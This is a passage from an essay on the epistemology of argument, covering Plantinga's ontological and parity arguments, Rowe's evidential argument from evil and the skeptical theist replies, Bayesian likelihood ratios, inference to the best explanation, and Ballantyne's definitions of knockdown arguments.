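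If the evidence permits credences as far apart as 0.05 and 0.95, one person might rationally believe Plantinga's conclusion while another rationally believes the mirror argument's. If it permits only credences from 0.3 to 0.7, and belief requires at least 0.9, no one can rationally believe either conclusion. The mirror argument does not establish which range is right, so it does not refute Plantinga's modest claim that his conclusion is rational to accept.

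It is more troubling for someone who accepts Plantinga's premise only because a maximally great being seems possible to her. If a world without such a being seems just as possible, she has equal grounds for two incompatible premises and ought to suspend judgement. To go on believing Plantinga's premise, she needs to find it more convincing than the other, as he evidently does.

He allows that a rational person might accept the mirror premise instead. An atheist can likewise allow that a rational person might be a theist. The philosopher William Rowe called this position friendly atheism. Permissivists and defenders of uniqueness disagree about whether people with the same evidence can rationally hold opposing views.

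### The parity argument

Another way to defend a belief is to compare it with one that everybody already considers reasonable, as Plantinga (1967) does in *God and Other Minds*. We believe that other people have thoughts and feelings, although we never observe these directly. Plantinga thinks the best argument for this belief is from analogy, in which I notice that certain mental states accompany my own behaviour and infer that similar states accompany similar behaviour in others.

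Plantinga considers the teleological argument the best argument for God. According to this argument, the universe resembles things we know to be designed, because in both cases the parts suit some purpose, so the universe probably has a designer too. Plantinga agrees with David Hume that this gives some support to the claim that the universe was designed, but none to the claims that there was only one designer or that the designer is all-knowing and perfectly good. He argues that the argument for other minds has the same fault. Since belief in other minds is obviously rational anyway, he tentatively concludes that belief in God is rational too.

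This conclusion does not require anyone to grant a premise about God's possibility. Its opponents already accept that belief in other minds is reasonable, so they have to find a relevant difference between the two beliefs. Oppy thinks the obvious difference is that people seriously dispute whether God exists, but not whether other people have minds. If belief in other minds is common sense that needs no argument, the failure of the best argument for it does little to undermine it, but we cannot assume the same of a disputed belief.

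Oppy finds a related difference in Plantinga's later work, where Plantinga suggests that good arguments can strengthen a wavering belief in God but are unlikely to strengthen belief in other minds, presumably because that belief does not waver. Marie-Louise Friquegnon objects in *God and other programs* that the alleged similarities between the two arguments do not hold, and that even if they did, they would support at most pantheism, the view that God and the universe are one.

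The parity argument works best against someone who says that belief in God must be unreasonable *because* the arguments for it fail, since that critic would have to say the same about belief in other minds. It works less well against a critic who thinks that only disputed beliefs need arguments. Plantinga's *Reason and Belief in God* claims that belief in God can be entirely proper without any argument, as belief in the past, in other persons and in material objects is. The comparison then no longer depends on two arguments sharing a fault, but the critic can still question whether belief in God belongs with these other beliefs.

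### Defences

A person can defend a view by answering an objection, without offering any new support. Suppose a scan of the hospital patient comes back normal, and the colleague says the infection would have shown up. The doctor answers that an early infection might not be visible yet, and that for all either of them knows, this one is early. She need not believe that it is early, because she only has to show that the normal scan does not make her diagnosis unreasonable.

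Philosophers call such an answer a *defence* when they discuss the problem of evil. A theodicy tries to give God's actual reason for permitting evil. Plantinga argues that lacking a theodicy does not make a theist irrational. He compares such a theist to someone who believes that Paul's decision to mow the lawn is connected with his movements in mowing it. That belief is not irrational, even though nobody can say exactly how the decision produces the movements.

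The objection determines what a defence has to do. The philosopher John Mackie claimed that theists contradict themselves when they say that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good and that evil exists. To answer him, a defence need only describe one possible situation, however unlikely, in which all three claims are true. Plantinga's free will defence uses the possibility that even an omnipotent God could not have created a world with as much good as ours and less evil, because such a world would depend on the free choices of its inhabitants.

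A story that is merely possible does not answer someone who says that evil makes God's existence *improbable*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter van Inwagen's stories in *The Problem of Evil* therefore have to be true for all anyone knows. This means they must not contradict known facts or be too incredible to take seriously. In one story, early humans lived in union with God and had powers that protected them from natural disasters, but they lost both by rebelling. God now wants to bring people back, but they must freely choose to return, and they won't unless they see how terrible the separation is. If God prevented every horror, they would be content to stay separated.

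Van Inwagen does not claim that this happened. He compares a defence to the story a lawyer tells to raise reasonable doubt about a client's guilt. A lawyer may even offer several stories that contradict one another, so long as each might be true.

Van Inwagen counts an argument from evil as a failure if it would not turn a neutral audience into atheists. The reviewer objects that such a defence may succeed by this standard even if the audience ends up thinking atheism much more probable than theism, without quite believing atheism.

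For example, suppose that an agnostic starts with a credence of 0.5 in God's existence. She thinks that the horrors of our world had a probability of 0.5 if there is no God. An objector says that they would have been almost impossible if God exists, but a defence persuades her that their probability would have been 0.1. The horrors are then five times as likely without God as with God, and her credence in God falls to about 0.17. If denying God's existence requires a credence of 0.1 or less, she still suspends judgement, so the argument from evil has failed by van Inwagen's standard, even though she now thinks theism much less probable than she did.

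On the same estimates, if belief requires a credence of at least 0.9, only someone who began with a credence of about 0.98 or higher could still believe in God. The defence lets such a person keep her belief but does not show that it was reasonable to start so high. The rest of her evidence has to show that. Plantinga gives the example of Feike, a man from Friesland. If nine out of ten Frisians cannot swim, Feike probably cannot either. But if he is also a lifeguard, and 99 out of 100 Frisian lifeguards can swim, it is reasonable to think that he can. A theist who grants that evil counts against God may have other evidence of this kind, or, as Plantinga prefers, a belief in God that is proper without it, but a defence does not establish either.

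### The charge of triviality

If a valid argument from a reasonable premise always shows that its conclusion is reasonable, then "p, therefore p" shows that p is reasonable whenever p is. Plantinga recognises that this standard is too lax. He imagines a person brought up to believe that the earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on without end. She may believe this rationally, given what she has been taught, but it would not give her a good argument that there are infinitely many turtles.

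The ontological argument may seem to have the same weakness. Plantinga compares it in *The Nature of Necessity* with the following one:

1. Either 7 + 5 = 13 or God exists.
2. 7 + 5 is not 13.
3. Therefore God exists.

As a theist he considers this argument sound, but he calls it "dialectically deficient" because hardly anyone would believe the first premise without inferring it from the conclusion. He denies that the ontological argument has to share this defect, since a person can find it plausible, without first believing in God, that maximal greatness is possible.

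Oppy replies that Plantinga has considered only people who doubt that God exists. The modest argument is for people who doubt that it is *reasonable* to believe in God, and they will equally doubt that it is reasonable to accept the possibility premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism. It adds that theists who accept the premise already have no trouble with the conclusion, and asks why the argument should show them that their belief is reasonable but not that it is true. Oppy also says that if the argument is enough to show theists that theism is reasonable, then the mirror argument shows atheists that atheism is reasonable.

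This seems right about people who already know how closely the premise and the conclusion are connected, but others may not have noticed the connection. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.8 to the claim that maximal greatness is possible and 0.3 to the claim that a maximally great being exists. She learns from Plantinga's argument that the two credences have to be equal. The argument doesn't settle whether she should raise the 0.3 or lower the 0.8, which depends on how good her grounds were for each. If she had thought hard about whether maximal greatness is possible and had only a vague impression that God was unlikely, she may end up with good reason to take theism more seriously.

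Someone who wants to show that theism is reasonable therefore has to support the possibility premise on grounds independent of theism. *Modal Ontological Arguments* surveys the main attempts. Leibniz thought that we may presume anything possible until someone proves otherwise. But then we may also presume it possible that someone knows that no perfect being exists. Nobody can know something false, so this presumption conflicts with the presumption that God is possible. Appeals to what we can conceive face a similar problem, because we also seem able to conceive of a world without a perfect being, such as one that contains nothing but an endless ocean of pink shrimp.

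Carl Kordig argued in 1981 that a most perfect being ought to exist, and that whatever ought to be the case is possible. A critic can answer that "ought" applies only to what some agent could bring about. The critic can also claim, with equal justification, that because privacy is valuable, there ought to be a being whose thoughts nobody else can know. If such a being is possible, then a necessarily existing and omniscient God is impossible.

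Alexander Pruss (2001) argues from religious experience that a maximally great being is possible. His principle is that whatever a person seems to perceive is at least possible. Some mystics have seemed to perceive such a being. His critics reply that people dream of flying at will, which may be impossible for human beings, and that other mystics have experienced an ultimate reality that is not a supreme being. They also doubt that an experience could reveal whether a being exists in every possible world or in all but one.

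Of these grounds, experience seems the most useful for the modest goal of showing that a view is reasonable, because a person can have the experience before she has any view about possible worlds. The conflicting reports make it hard to show that theism is *more* reasonable than atheism, but they do less to undermine the claim that a mystic may reasonably trust her own experience. The doubt about what an experience could reveal also applies to her, however, and she would have to answer it without assuming that the being she met was God.

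The doctor in the hospital is better placed because her colleague can check the blood test's error rate without first deciding whether this patient is infected, or whether it is reasonable to think so.

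## Arguments that aim to show a view is more reasonable than its rivals

The doctor's colleague may grant that her diagnosis is reasonable and still prefer his own. To change his mind, she has to show that hers is better supported, and how hard that is depends on the alternative. She can compare the infection with the autoimmune disease he favours, or with the patient having no infection. She can also argue that believing the diagnosis is a better response to the file than suspending judgement. Chisholm's expression "more reasonable than" covers all three comparisons.

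The table gives probabilities for three patients. Belief again takes a credence of at least 0.9.

| Infection | Autoimmune disease, no infection | Neither | Is infection likelier than the autoimmune disease? | Is infection likelier than not? | Is it likely enough to believe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | yes | no | no |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | yes | yes | yes |

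An infection is the most likely diagnosis for the first patient, but she probably doesn't have one. The second patient probably does have an infection, but the doctor should still suspend judgement.

A view that is more probable than its negation is also more probable than every view incompatible with it, because each incompatible view is just one way for the negation to be true. For example, a rival diagnosis that excludes infection can never be more probable than "no infection". Showing that a view is more probable than one rival establishes much less. But a view that is less probable than even one incompatible rival must have a probability below one half.

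### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a view H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same rule holds for not-H. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more likely the evidence is if the view is true than if it is false. The evidence favours the view if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

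If an infection is rarer, and only 5 in 100 patients with these symptoms have it, the odds are 1 to 19. A test is positive for 60% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6. It raises the odds to 6 to 19, which gives a credence of 6/25, or 0.24, that the patient is infected. In a group of 1,000 such patients, 30 of the 50 infected patients and 95 of the 950 others test positive.

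The test result strongly favours infection, but a patient who tests positive is still about three times as likely to be uninfected as infected. If the doctor says "the evidence supports infection", her colleague can agree about the test and still think the patient is probably not infected.

In *The Existence of God*, Swinburne names the two things she might mean. He calls an argument a correct *C-inductive* argument if its premises raise the probability of its conclusion, and a correct *P-inductive* argument if they make the conclusion more probable than not. Both are judged against background knowledge. The positive test gives the doctor a C-inductive argument but not a P-inductive one. An argument can also be P-inductive without being C-inductive. If new evidence lowers a claim's probability from 0.95 to 0.8, the claim is still more probable than not, although the evidence counts against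 it.

Swinburne argues that several arguments for God's existence together make it more probable than not, though he does not expect any single argument to do so. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how such a cumulative case can work. If a second test is independent of the first and has the same error rates, another positive result raises the odds to 36 to 19, a credence of about 0.65. A third such result raises them to 216 to 19, a credence of about 0.92, even though none of the three results would have justified belief alone.

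The tests have to be independent both among infected patients and among uninfected ones. Some people might have a harmless antibody that sets off all three tests. If half the uninfected patients who test positive once test positive again, while infected patients still test positive 60% of the time, the second result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the credence from 0.24 to about 0.27. A critic of a cumulative case can therefore accept every piece of evidence in it and object that the pieces share a source of error.

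### Whether evil makes atheism more reasonable than theism

William Rowe, the friendly atheist, argued that suffering is evidence against God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* describes the two cases he relied on. In one, a fawn burned in a forest fire lies in agony for days before it dies. In the other, a real case, a man raped and murdered a five-year-old girl in Flint, Michigan. Rowe assumes that an all-powerful and perfectly good God would permit such suffering only if he could not otherwise secure a greater good or prevent an equal or worse evil. No good we know of seems to require either event. Rowe infers that probably no good at all does, and therefore that God probably does not exist.

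Howard-Snyder and Bergmann (2001), in *Grounds for Belief in God Aside, Does Evil Make Atheism More Reasonable*, answer no to the question in their title. They hold that evil makes atheism more reasonable than theism only if somebody has a good argument showing how it does. They say every premise, inference and assumption in a good argument must be more reasonable to affirm than to refrain from affirming. So each step must be more reasonable than suspending judgement, although the conclusion only compares atheism with theism.

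Howard-Snyder and Bergmann think Rowe's inference fails this test. They call it a "noseeum" argument, the philosopher Stephen Wykstra's term for reasoning that there aren't any because we don't see any. Such arguments are sometimes good. If you look carefully in the fridge and see no milk, there is probably none. But if you look at a distant garden and see no slugs, you have learned very little about whether there are any. On their account, failing to see something makes its absence probable only if you would probably have seen it had it been there.

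Failing to see something can make its absence more likely than its presence, even if you would probably have missed it. Suppose that half of all gardens have slugs and that you would have a 30% chance of noticing them. In 100 gardens, you would miss the slugs in 35 of the 50 that have them, and you would also see none in the 50 that have none. A garden where you see no slugs therefore has a 50 in 85 chance, or about 59%, of being free of them. When presence and absence start out equally likely, any real chance of noticing the thing is enough for this result.

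Their objection to Rowe doesn't depend on the exact principle, however, because they deny that we can estimate our chance of noticing God's reasons. They compare us to a student with a year of high school physics who can't understand a theory in quantum mechanics but shouldn't conclude that it makes no sense. They add that human beings seem to have discovered fundamental goods gradually, so it would not be surprising if some remain undiscovered. They claim only that we are in no position to call the chance low, middling or high, not that we would probably miss God's reasons.

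Kraay (2007) mostly agrees. He allows that there may be modest initial support for the claim that we would probably know of a satisfactory explanation of evil if there were one, but he rejects four more ambitious arguments for it.

Rowe later put his case in terms of probabilities, using an illustration that *Reply to Rowe* (Bergmann and Howard-Snyder 2001) discusses. There is an even chance that Smith is in town tonight, and if he is, an even chance that he is at the concert. You learn that he is not at the concert. Since he could not have been there if he were out of town, the probability that he is in town falls from one half to one third. Rowe reasons the same way about God. He starts with a probability of 0.5 that God exists. If God exists, he says, the probability is 0.5 that no good we know of justifies the evils we see. If God does not exist, it is certain that no good justifies him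 in permitting anything. So, given that no good we know of justifies these evils, the probability that God exists also falls to one third.

Bergmann and Howard-Snyder question the basis for the second 0.5. If God's reasons would almost certainly be beyond us, we should expect not to find them, so our failure to find them is almost no evidence against God's existence. If the second 0.5 is replaced with 0.95, that failure lowers the probability that God exists only from 0.5 to about 0.49.

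Howard-Snyder and Bergmann are right that Rowe has not justified his figure, but if the unknown probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that God exists is somewhere from 0 to 0.5. Atheism then fails to come out more reasonable only because values at or very near 1 have not been ruled out. Anyone who gives appreciable weight to lower values should think that the evils count somewhat against God's existence. Howard-Snyder and Bergmann would have to reply that we know too little to assign even rough weights.

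They also question whether we know that no familiar good would justify permitting the murder. They suggest that the girl and her murderer might one day be completely reconciled and happy together in God's presence, and they do not think we can judge whether this would outweigh the crime or require something like it. Oppy thinks that any justification must lie in goods for the girl herself, and he finds it obscene to suppose that she needed to suffer this to gain eternal happiness.

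In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) admits that such objections have "somewhat diminished" his confidence in the step from known goods to all goods. He tries to strengthen the argument by using a comparison that theists favour, between God and the parents of a small child who cannot understand why she has to be in hospital. Rowe replies that loving parents stay with the child and tell her that they love her, while many people have suffered horribly with no sense of God's presence. He counts this as further evidence against God's existence.

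Howard-Snyder and Bergmann had already answered an earlier form of this argument. They replied that God might also have a reason for silence that we cannot see, so the argument relies on another noseeum assumption. Rowe concedes that his comparison does not refute them.

Rowe has a better reply to the claim that theism would lead us to expect hidden reasons. The existence of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being does not imply that the goods which justify suffering lie in an afterlife. Adding that belief produces what Rowe calls *expanded* theism, which may predict our ignorance well but is less probable to begin with because it claims more. For example, the extra belief might have a probability of 0.2 if God exists. We might be certain to miss God's reasons if the belief is true, and have a 0.1 chance of missing them if it is false. The probability that we miss them, if God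 exists, would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. A theist cannot treat this probability as 1 without first giving a reason to accept the extra belief.

Rowe also thinks that his opponents' scepticism threatens their own faith. Christians expect eternal life because a loving God would surely want it for them. But if we know so little about what goods there are, for all we know some greater good, such as the redemption of the fallen angels, requires God to withhold eternal life from human beings. In *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Almeida and Oppy raise a similar worry about morality. If we cannot rule out a hidden good that justifies God in permitting a murder, it is unclear how we can be sure that we ought to prevent one. Bergmann and Michael Rea deny that scepticism about God's reasons undermines ordinary moral practice. If these objections succeed, theists who use this scepticism to block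 Rowe's inference must also doubt other things they believe, though the inference itself may still be unsound.

Other arguments from evil may avoid the inference. Howard-Snyder and Bergmann mention one by Michael Tooley, who claims that suffering is justified only if it is for the sufferer's own sake, and that the fawn cannot benefit from its last days. If both claims are true, no undiscovered good could justify the fawn's suffering. Howard-Snyder and Bergmann question the first claim with the example of a state that takes a citizen's land to build an irrigation canal that others need to survive.

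### Total evidence

The exchange sets aside the grounds for believing in God, so even if Rowe's argument succeeds, it shows only that atheism is more reasonable on part of the evidence. Rowe accepts this. He thinks a theist with stronger reasons to believe, such as a religious experience, may be justified in concluding that some unknown good explains the fawn's suffering. This theist reverses Rowe's argument by starting from God's existence and inferring that no suffering is pointless. Rowe named this reversal after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

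On Rowe's figures, evil lowers the odds that God exists from even to 1 to 2. If a person has other, independent evidence that is six times as likely if God exists as if he doesn't, her odds rise to 3 to 1. She can agree with Rowe about evil and still think that God probably exists. *Rowe's Arguments from Evil*, an essay by Oppy, suggests that Rowe's considered view was roughly that theists and atheists may reasonably disagree about whether the rest of the evidence outweighs suffering, but that everyone should agree that suffering is evidence against God.

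So an argument can show that one body of evidence favors a rival view without giving someone any reason to switch to that view. But she does have to take that evidence into account. A theist can legitimately use the Moorean reversal only if her reasons for believing in God are strong enough after she has counted suffering against them.

### Inference to the best explanation

Likelihood ratios are easiest to find when both hypotheses are definite, as when the doctor compares infection with the autoimmune disease. The hypothesis that the patient is not infected is harder to use because it covers the autoimmune disease, a drug reaction and conditions that nobody has described. To work out how probable the symptoms are if the patient is not infected, the doctor has to average over all of these, weighting each by its probability.

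Paul Draper's argument from evil has this form. In a 1989 paper he compared theism with the hypothesis that no supernatural person, kind or cruel, is responsible for the condition of living things. He argued that the pattern of pain and pleasure in the world is much less surprising on this hypothesis than on theism. Howard-Snyder and Bergmann agree that his argument does not seem to depend on whether we would see God's reasons, though they think much of the later discussion suggests that it also falls short of their standard. If Draper is right about the evidence, and theism was not much more probable than its rival to begin with, then theism is now less probable than that rival. Since the two are incompatible, theism is then more likely false than true, but it does not follow that the rival is probable.

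People often go further and conclude that the best explanation is true. A detective lists the suspects, finds that the butler's guilt accounts best for the clues, and decides that the butler did it. This is *inference to the best explanation*, which is common in science and philosophy. "Best" usually means some mixture of fitting the evidence, being simple, and agreeing with what we already know.

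The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objects in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that our best explanation may be the best of a bad lot. We can only choose among the theories that somebody has thought of. To believe the top-ranked theory, we need some reason to think that the truth is probably among them, and ranking them doesn't give us one. Suppose a doctor gives infection a probability of 30%, an autoimmune disease 10% and a drug reaction 10%, and leaves the remaining 50% for conditions she has not considered. Infection has a 60% chance if the right answer is among the three she has considered, but only a 30% chance overall.

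Van Fraassen's objection challenges the step from the comparative conclusion to the belief that the patient has an infection. The comparative conclusion still holds, since infection really is three times as likely as either of the other explanations. One could complete the list by adding "something else", but that isn't a specific explanation, so it is hard to say how well it fits the evidence. A doctor can at least check the records to see how often similar patients turned out to have something nobody had suspected.

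Peter Lipton replied in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless the background theories they use to rank them were largely true. Those background theories were once the best available, so choosing the best must have led to the truth before. This is a fair answer to someone who grants that scientists rank theories well and doubts only that the true theory is among those they rank. It helps less in philosophy, where there is no comparable agreement on background theories.

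### Weighing costs

Many philosophers compare theories by their advantages and disadvantages. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) was the best-known defender of this method. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he writes that arguments hardly ever refute a philosophical theory conclusively, but show what one has to accept to keep it. Once philosophers have worked out what each theory requires them to accept, they may still disagree about whether its advantages make that worth accepting.

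Lewis's own most famous theory is unusually hard to accept. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he argues that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and that some contain real talking donkeys. He admits that this conflicts with common sense, but he thinks that it greatly simplifies our account of possibility, properties and much else, and that this is a reason to believe it. He also argues that theories closer to common sense, which treat possible worlds as something like stories or descriptions, have problems that are easy to miss, such as having to take the notion of possibility for granted.

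Oppy applies a similar method to whole worldviews. He thinks the debate about God should compare theism with naturalism, the view that there are only natural causes and natural things. His reason, given in *Prospects for Successful Proofs of Theism or Atheism*, is that atheism merely denies theism and has no worldview of its own. He asks whether each worldview is consistent, how much it is committed to, how well it explains the data and how well it fits with established theories. He argues that naturalism starts with an advantage, because theists believe in supernatural causes as well as natural ones, and that theism can offset this advantage only by explaining some things better.

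Oppy concludes that naturalism has an advantage over theism in accounting for suffering. Naturalists need to add nothing to their view to accommodate the distribution of suffering, while theists usually add an afterlife, fallen angels or goods beyond our understanding. He leaves open whether theism offsets this disadvantage elsewhere, for instance by better explaining consciousness or why the laws of nature permit life. He also denies that Rowe's argument shows naturalism's advantage, partly because it does not compare theism with another worldview and partly because he judges an argument by whether it ought to persuade its opponents.

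Oppy's two appeals to economy differ in strength. Theism with an afterlife cannot be more probable than theism alone, because it adds a claim to theism. Theism does not add to naturalism in the same way, since naturalism includes the claim that nothing supernatural exists, which theists reject. The probability calculus therefore does not by itself favor naturalism. Oppy needs a separate principle that theories with fewer kinds of thing are more likely to be true, or at least more reasonable to believe, and a theist may give that principle little weight.

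Oppy avoids probabilities because he sees no good way to settle reasonable disagreements about how probable theories are before the evidence comes in. But weighing the theories' strengths and weaknesses directly seems to leave a similar disagreement about how much each one matters. Two people could agree on how well each theory does in every respect and still rank the theories differently. For example, suppose one theory scores 8 out of 10 for simplicity and 5 for explanation, while another scores 5 and 7. If both virtues matter equally, the first theory wins by 13 to 12, but if explanation counts double, the second wins by 19 to 18.

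János Tőzsér thinks this should worry philosophers who settle for a consistent theory that fits their own intuitions. In *Metaphilosophical Skepticism and its Discontents*, Syndicate's symposium on his book, one contributor accepts that personal taste probably affects how philosophers judge simplicity and elegance. But scientists rely on the same judgements when several theories fit the data equally well, so the contributor thinks Tőzsér cannot criticise philosophers alone. A critic could accept the parallel and advise physicists in that position to suspend judgement too.

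How the criteria are weighted does not matter if one theory does at least as well as its rival on every criterion and better on one. To use this argument, a naturalist would have to show that theism does not explain anything better than naturalism does, including consciousness and the laws of nature. The naturalist would also have to persuade theists that simplicity counts in a theory's favor.

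## Arguments that aim to show denial is irrational

An argument that compares two theories leaves people free to weigh the theories' merits differently. A speaker may instead want to show that denying her conclusion is irrational. A knockdown argument would also show that suspending judgement on it is irrational.

### Four definitions of a knockdown argument

Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, considers four definitions of a knockdown argument. On the first, an argument is knockdown if all the experts accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. This idea comes from van Inwagen, who once believed there was such an argument for Church's Thesis, a claim about which mathematical functions a mechanical procedure can compute. He later learned that László Kalmár, an important authority, was inclined to think the thesis false. Van Inwagen was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational,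 so he stopped believing the argument was knockdown.

But experts may all be biased in favour of a terrible argument that outsiders can see through, and some may never have heard of a good one. Ballantyne's second definition is therefore about how people ought to respond. It requires that anyone who understood the argument would be irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. Van Inwagen similarly thinks that anyone who denies that the continents move either does not fully appreciate the evidence or is "intellectually perverse".

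This definition fails if a person has reason to doubt her own understanding. For example, Claire understands a knockdown argument, but before accepting its conclusion she gets excellent but misleading evidence that she has accidentally eaten peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. Since she knows that peyote interferes with thinking, it is rational for her not to accept the conclusion yet. The third definition therefore covers only people who understand the argument and have no defeater for their belief that they understand it.

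The last revision deals with weak arguments. Wilson understands an argument whose premises give its conclusion only slight support. He would see that they support it if he thought for a few moments, but he doesn't, and he rejects the argument for no reason. Ballantyne thinks that Wilson is somewhat irrational and that anyone else in his position would be too, so the third definition wrongly counts the weak argument as knockdown. Ballantyne answers that irrationality, like crime, comes in degrees. The final definition requires that it be *strongly* irrational for such people not to accept the conclusion.

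Wilson's case doesn't quite show that this revision is necessary. Someone who has thought about the weak argument for a few moments understands it and rationally declines to accept its conclusion. The argument therefore fails the third definition even without the revision, because that definition applies to everyone who understands the argument.

Degrees of irrationality are still useful. Ballantyne leaves open how to measure them, but one could measure the distance between a person's credence and the nearest credence her evidence permits. Suppose again that belief requires a credence of at least 0.9 and denial a credence of at most 0.1, and that the evidence permits credences from 0.92 to 0.99. Someone at 0.89 suspends judgement and is only 0.03 too low, while someone at 0.05 denies the claim and is 0.87 too low. An argument that produced this range would make denial strongly irrational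 but some suspended judgement only slightly irrational, so it would not be knockdown.

### Knockdown arguments for false conclusions

Ballantyne defines a knockdown argument in terms of evidence and rationality, so a knockdown argument can have a false conclusion. His example is the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. He says the best physicists all agreed it was everywhere, and he finds it plausible that they had knockdown arguments for its existence. Physicists came to reject the ether after Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, and there are now knockdown arguments against it.

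The example shows that the definition needs a further restriction. A physicist today can understand the old argument, have no doubt that she understands it, and still rationally reject it because she knows about relativity. If the argument was ever knockdown, it was knockdown only for people without that later evidence. Whether it was knockdown even for them is debatable, since on Ballantyne's own account the physicists' agreement does not establish this. But the ether example is not needed to show that someone can have strong evidence for a falsehood, since a doctor whose laboratory has swapped two tubes can have it too.

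### The Moorean shift

People who dislike a conclusion can often reject a premise instead. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers argues against physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, by imagining zombies. These are creatures that are physically just like us but have no conscious experience. A simplified version of his argument has two premises:

1. We can consistently conceive of zombies.
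2. If we can consistently conceive of zombies, physicalism is false.

Suppose a physicalist has a credence of 0.9 in physicalism and 0.8 in each of the two premises of an argument against it. Each premise then has an uncertainty of 0.2, so by the uncertainty bound, her credence that physicalism is false must be at least 0.6. But her credence in physicalism leaves only 0.1 for that conclusion, so her three credences are inconsistent.

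She could lower her credence in physicalism to 0.4, or she could keep it at 0.9 and lower her credence in each premise to 0.55. The premises' uncertainties would then add up to 0.9, which is just enough to allow a credence of 0.9 in physicalism. She could still think each premise more likely true than false.

A valid argument shows only that its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion, and it leaves open which of them to give up. Someone who denies the conclusion can therefore reject a premise instead. This move is often called the Moorean shift, because Rowe named it after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptical arguments by saying he was surer that he knew a pencil existed than that the sceptic's premises were true.

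The shift is sometimes obviously right. Anyone who sees an apparent proof that 1 equals 2 should conclude that it contains a mistake, even before finding it. But a member of the Flat Earth Society is obviously wrong to maintain his view by supposing that all the photographs from space are fake. His beliefs may be consistent, but his evidence doesn't justify his confidence that the photographs are fake.

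The shift can also be a reasonable response to other evidence rather than stubbornness. Suppose the physicalist first considers the two premises apart from everything else she knows. She gives each 0.8, treats them as independent, and assumes that physicalism is true if either is false. Her credence that physicalism is false is then 0.64. She then considers the success of brain science, which she thinks is 16 times as likely if physicalism is true as if it is false. Her credence that physicalism is false falls to 0.1, and her credence in each premise falls to 0.5. She may be wrong about how strong this evidence is, but if she is right, she ought to doubt the premises more than she did at first.

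### What blocks the escape

An opponent can keep her credence in a conclusion low by lowering her credences in the premises. To prevent this, a speaker has to show that nobody can rationally lower them far enough. A premise's floor is the lowest credence in it that the evidence permits. If both premises of the zombie argument have a floor of 0.7, each has an uncertainty of at most 0.3. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't rationally exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, so a rational credence that physicalism is false is at least 0.4. The physicalist can then rationally have a credence of at most 0.6 in physicalism, so she can't keep a credence of 0.9.

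The floors make confident denial irrational, but she may still be able to suspend judgement. They do not even show that it is rational to believe that physicalism is false, because they do not establish that any credence of 0.9 or more is permitted.

If each of an argument's n premises has a floor of f, the conclusion has a floor of at least 1 − n(1 − f), or zero if that figure is negative. The table shows how high each premise's floor must be for this bound to guarantee the result.

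| Number of premises | Floor for denial to be irrational | Floor for suspended judgement to be irrational too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.10 | at least 0.90 |
| 2 | above 0.55 | at least 0.95 |
| 3 | above 0.70 | at least 0.97 |
| 5 | above 0.82 | at least 0.98 |
| 10 | above 0.91 | at least 0.99 |

The figures for denial also show the highest credence that someone who confidently denies the conclusion can have in every premise at once. With ten premises, she can give each a credence of 0.91, which is high enough to count as belief, and still give the conclusion only 0.1. A speaker who gets her to agree to the premises one at a time may therefore have made no progress. The figures in the last column assume that a high enough credence amounts to belief, which the lottery makes doubtful.

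In *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, Tőzsér (2023) requires a compelling argument to be deductive and to meet two conditions. First, nobody who sufficiently understands the premises and the reasons for them can rationally deny the premises. Second, nobody who sees that the conclusion follows can rationally deny it. An argument can meet the first condition but not the second. It would be irrational to deny that a fair coin will land heads, since the chance is one half. But an argument could have four such premises, each about a different coin, and conclude that all four coins will land heads. That conclusion has a probability of only 0.0625, so it is rational to deny it.

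The floors must also reflect all the evidence, including any against the conclusion. The physicalist's premises seemed to warrant 0.8 until she considered brain science. So a speaker who defends each premise in isolation has not yet shown that its floor is high enough.

### Premises that nobody could have reason to reject

Some philosophers look for premises that would be self-defeating to deny. Tőzsér describes an argument of this kind, which Robert Lockie takes from Epicurus. Its premises are that we have epistemic duties (duties about what to believe) and that if we have them, determinism is false. Determinism is the view that past events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The second premise is based on the idea that determinism might make it impossible to fulfil these duties.

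The defence of the first premise allows that the premise may be false. Suppose all the evidence suggested that we have no epistemic duties. If we had none, the evidence could not oblige us to give up our belief in them. So, the argument goes, nobody can rationally reject that belief. Guy Kahane uses similar reasoning about value. If nothing were better than anything else, believing that nothing has value would not be better either, even as a matter of evidence.

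This reasoning seems to show less than it is meant to. If there are no epistemic duties, nobody has a duty to stop believing in them, but nobody violates a duty by denying them either. Perhaps nobody can be *required* to reject the premise, but it does not follow that rejecting it is irrational. Even if rejecting it were irrational, a person might suspend judgement instead. Tőzsér himself calls the step from "we cannot rationally reject this" to "we must hold this true" debatable. The second premise would also need a high floor of its own.

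### Whether philosophy has knockdown arguments

Van Inwagen shares Lewis's view that philosophy has no knockdown arguments, or hardly any. Lewis makes a possible exception for Edmund Gettier and Kurt Gödel. Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified true belief need not be knowledge. For instance, someone may glance at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason for it, but most people would say she doesn't know the time. Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of a suitable kind can settle every question in arithmetic.

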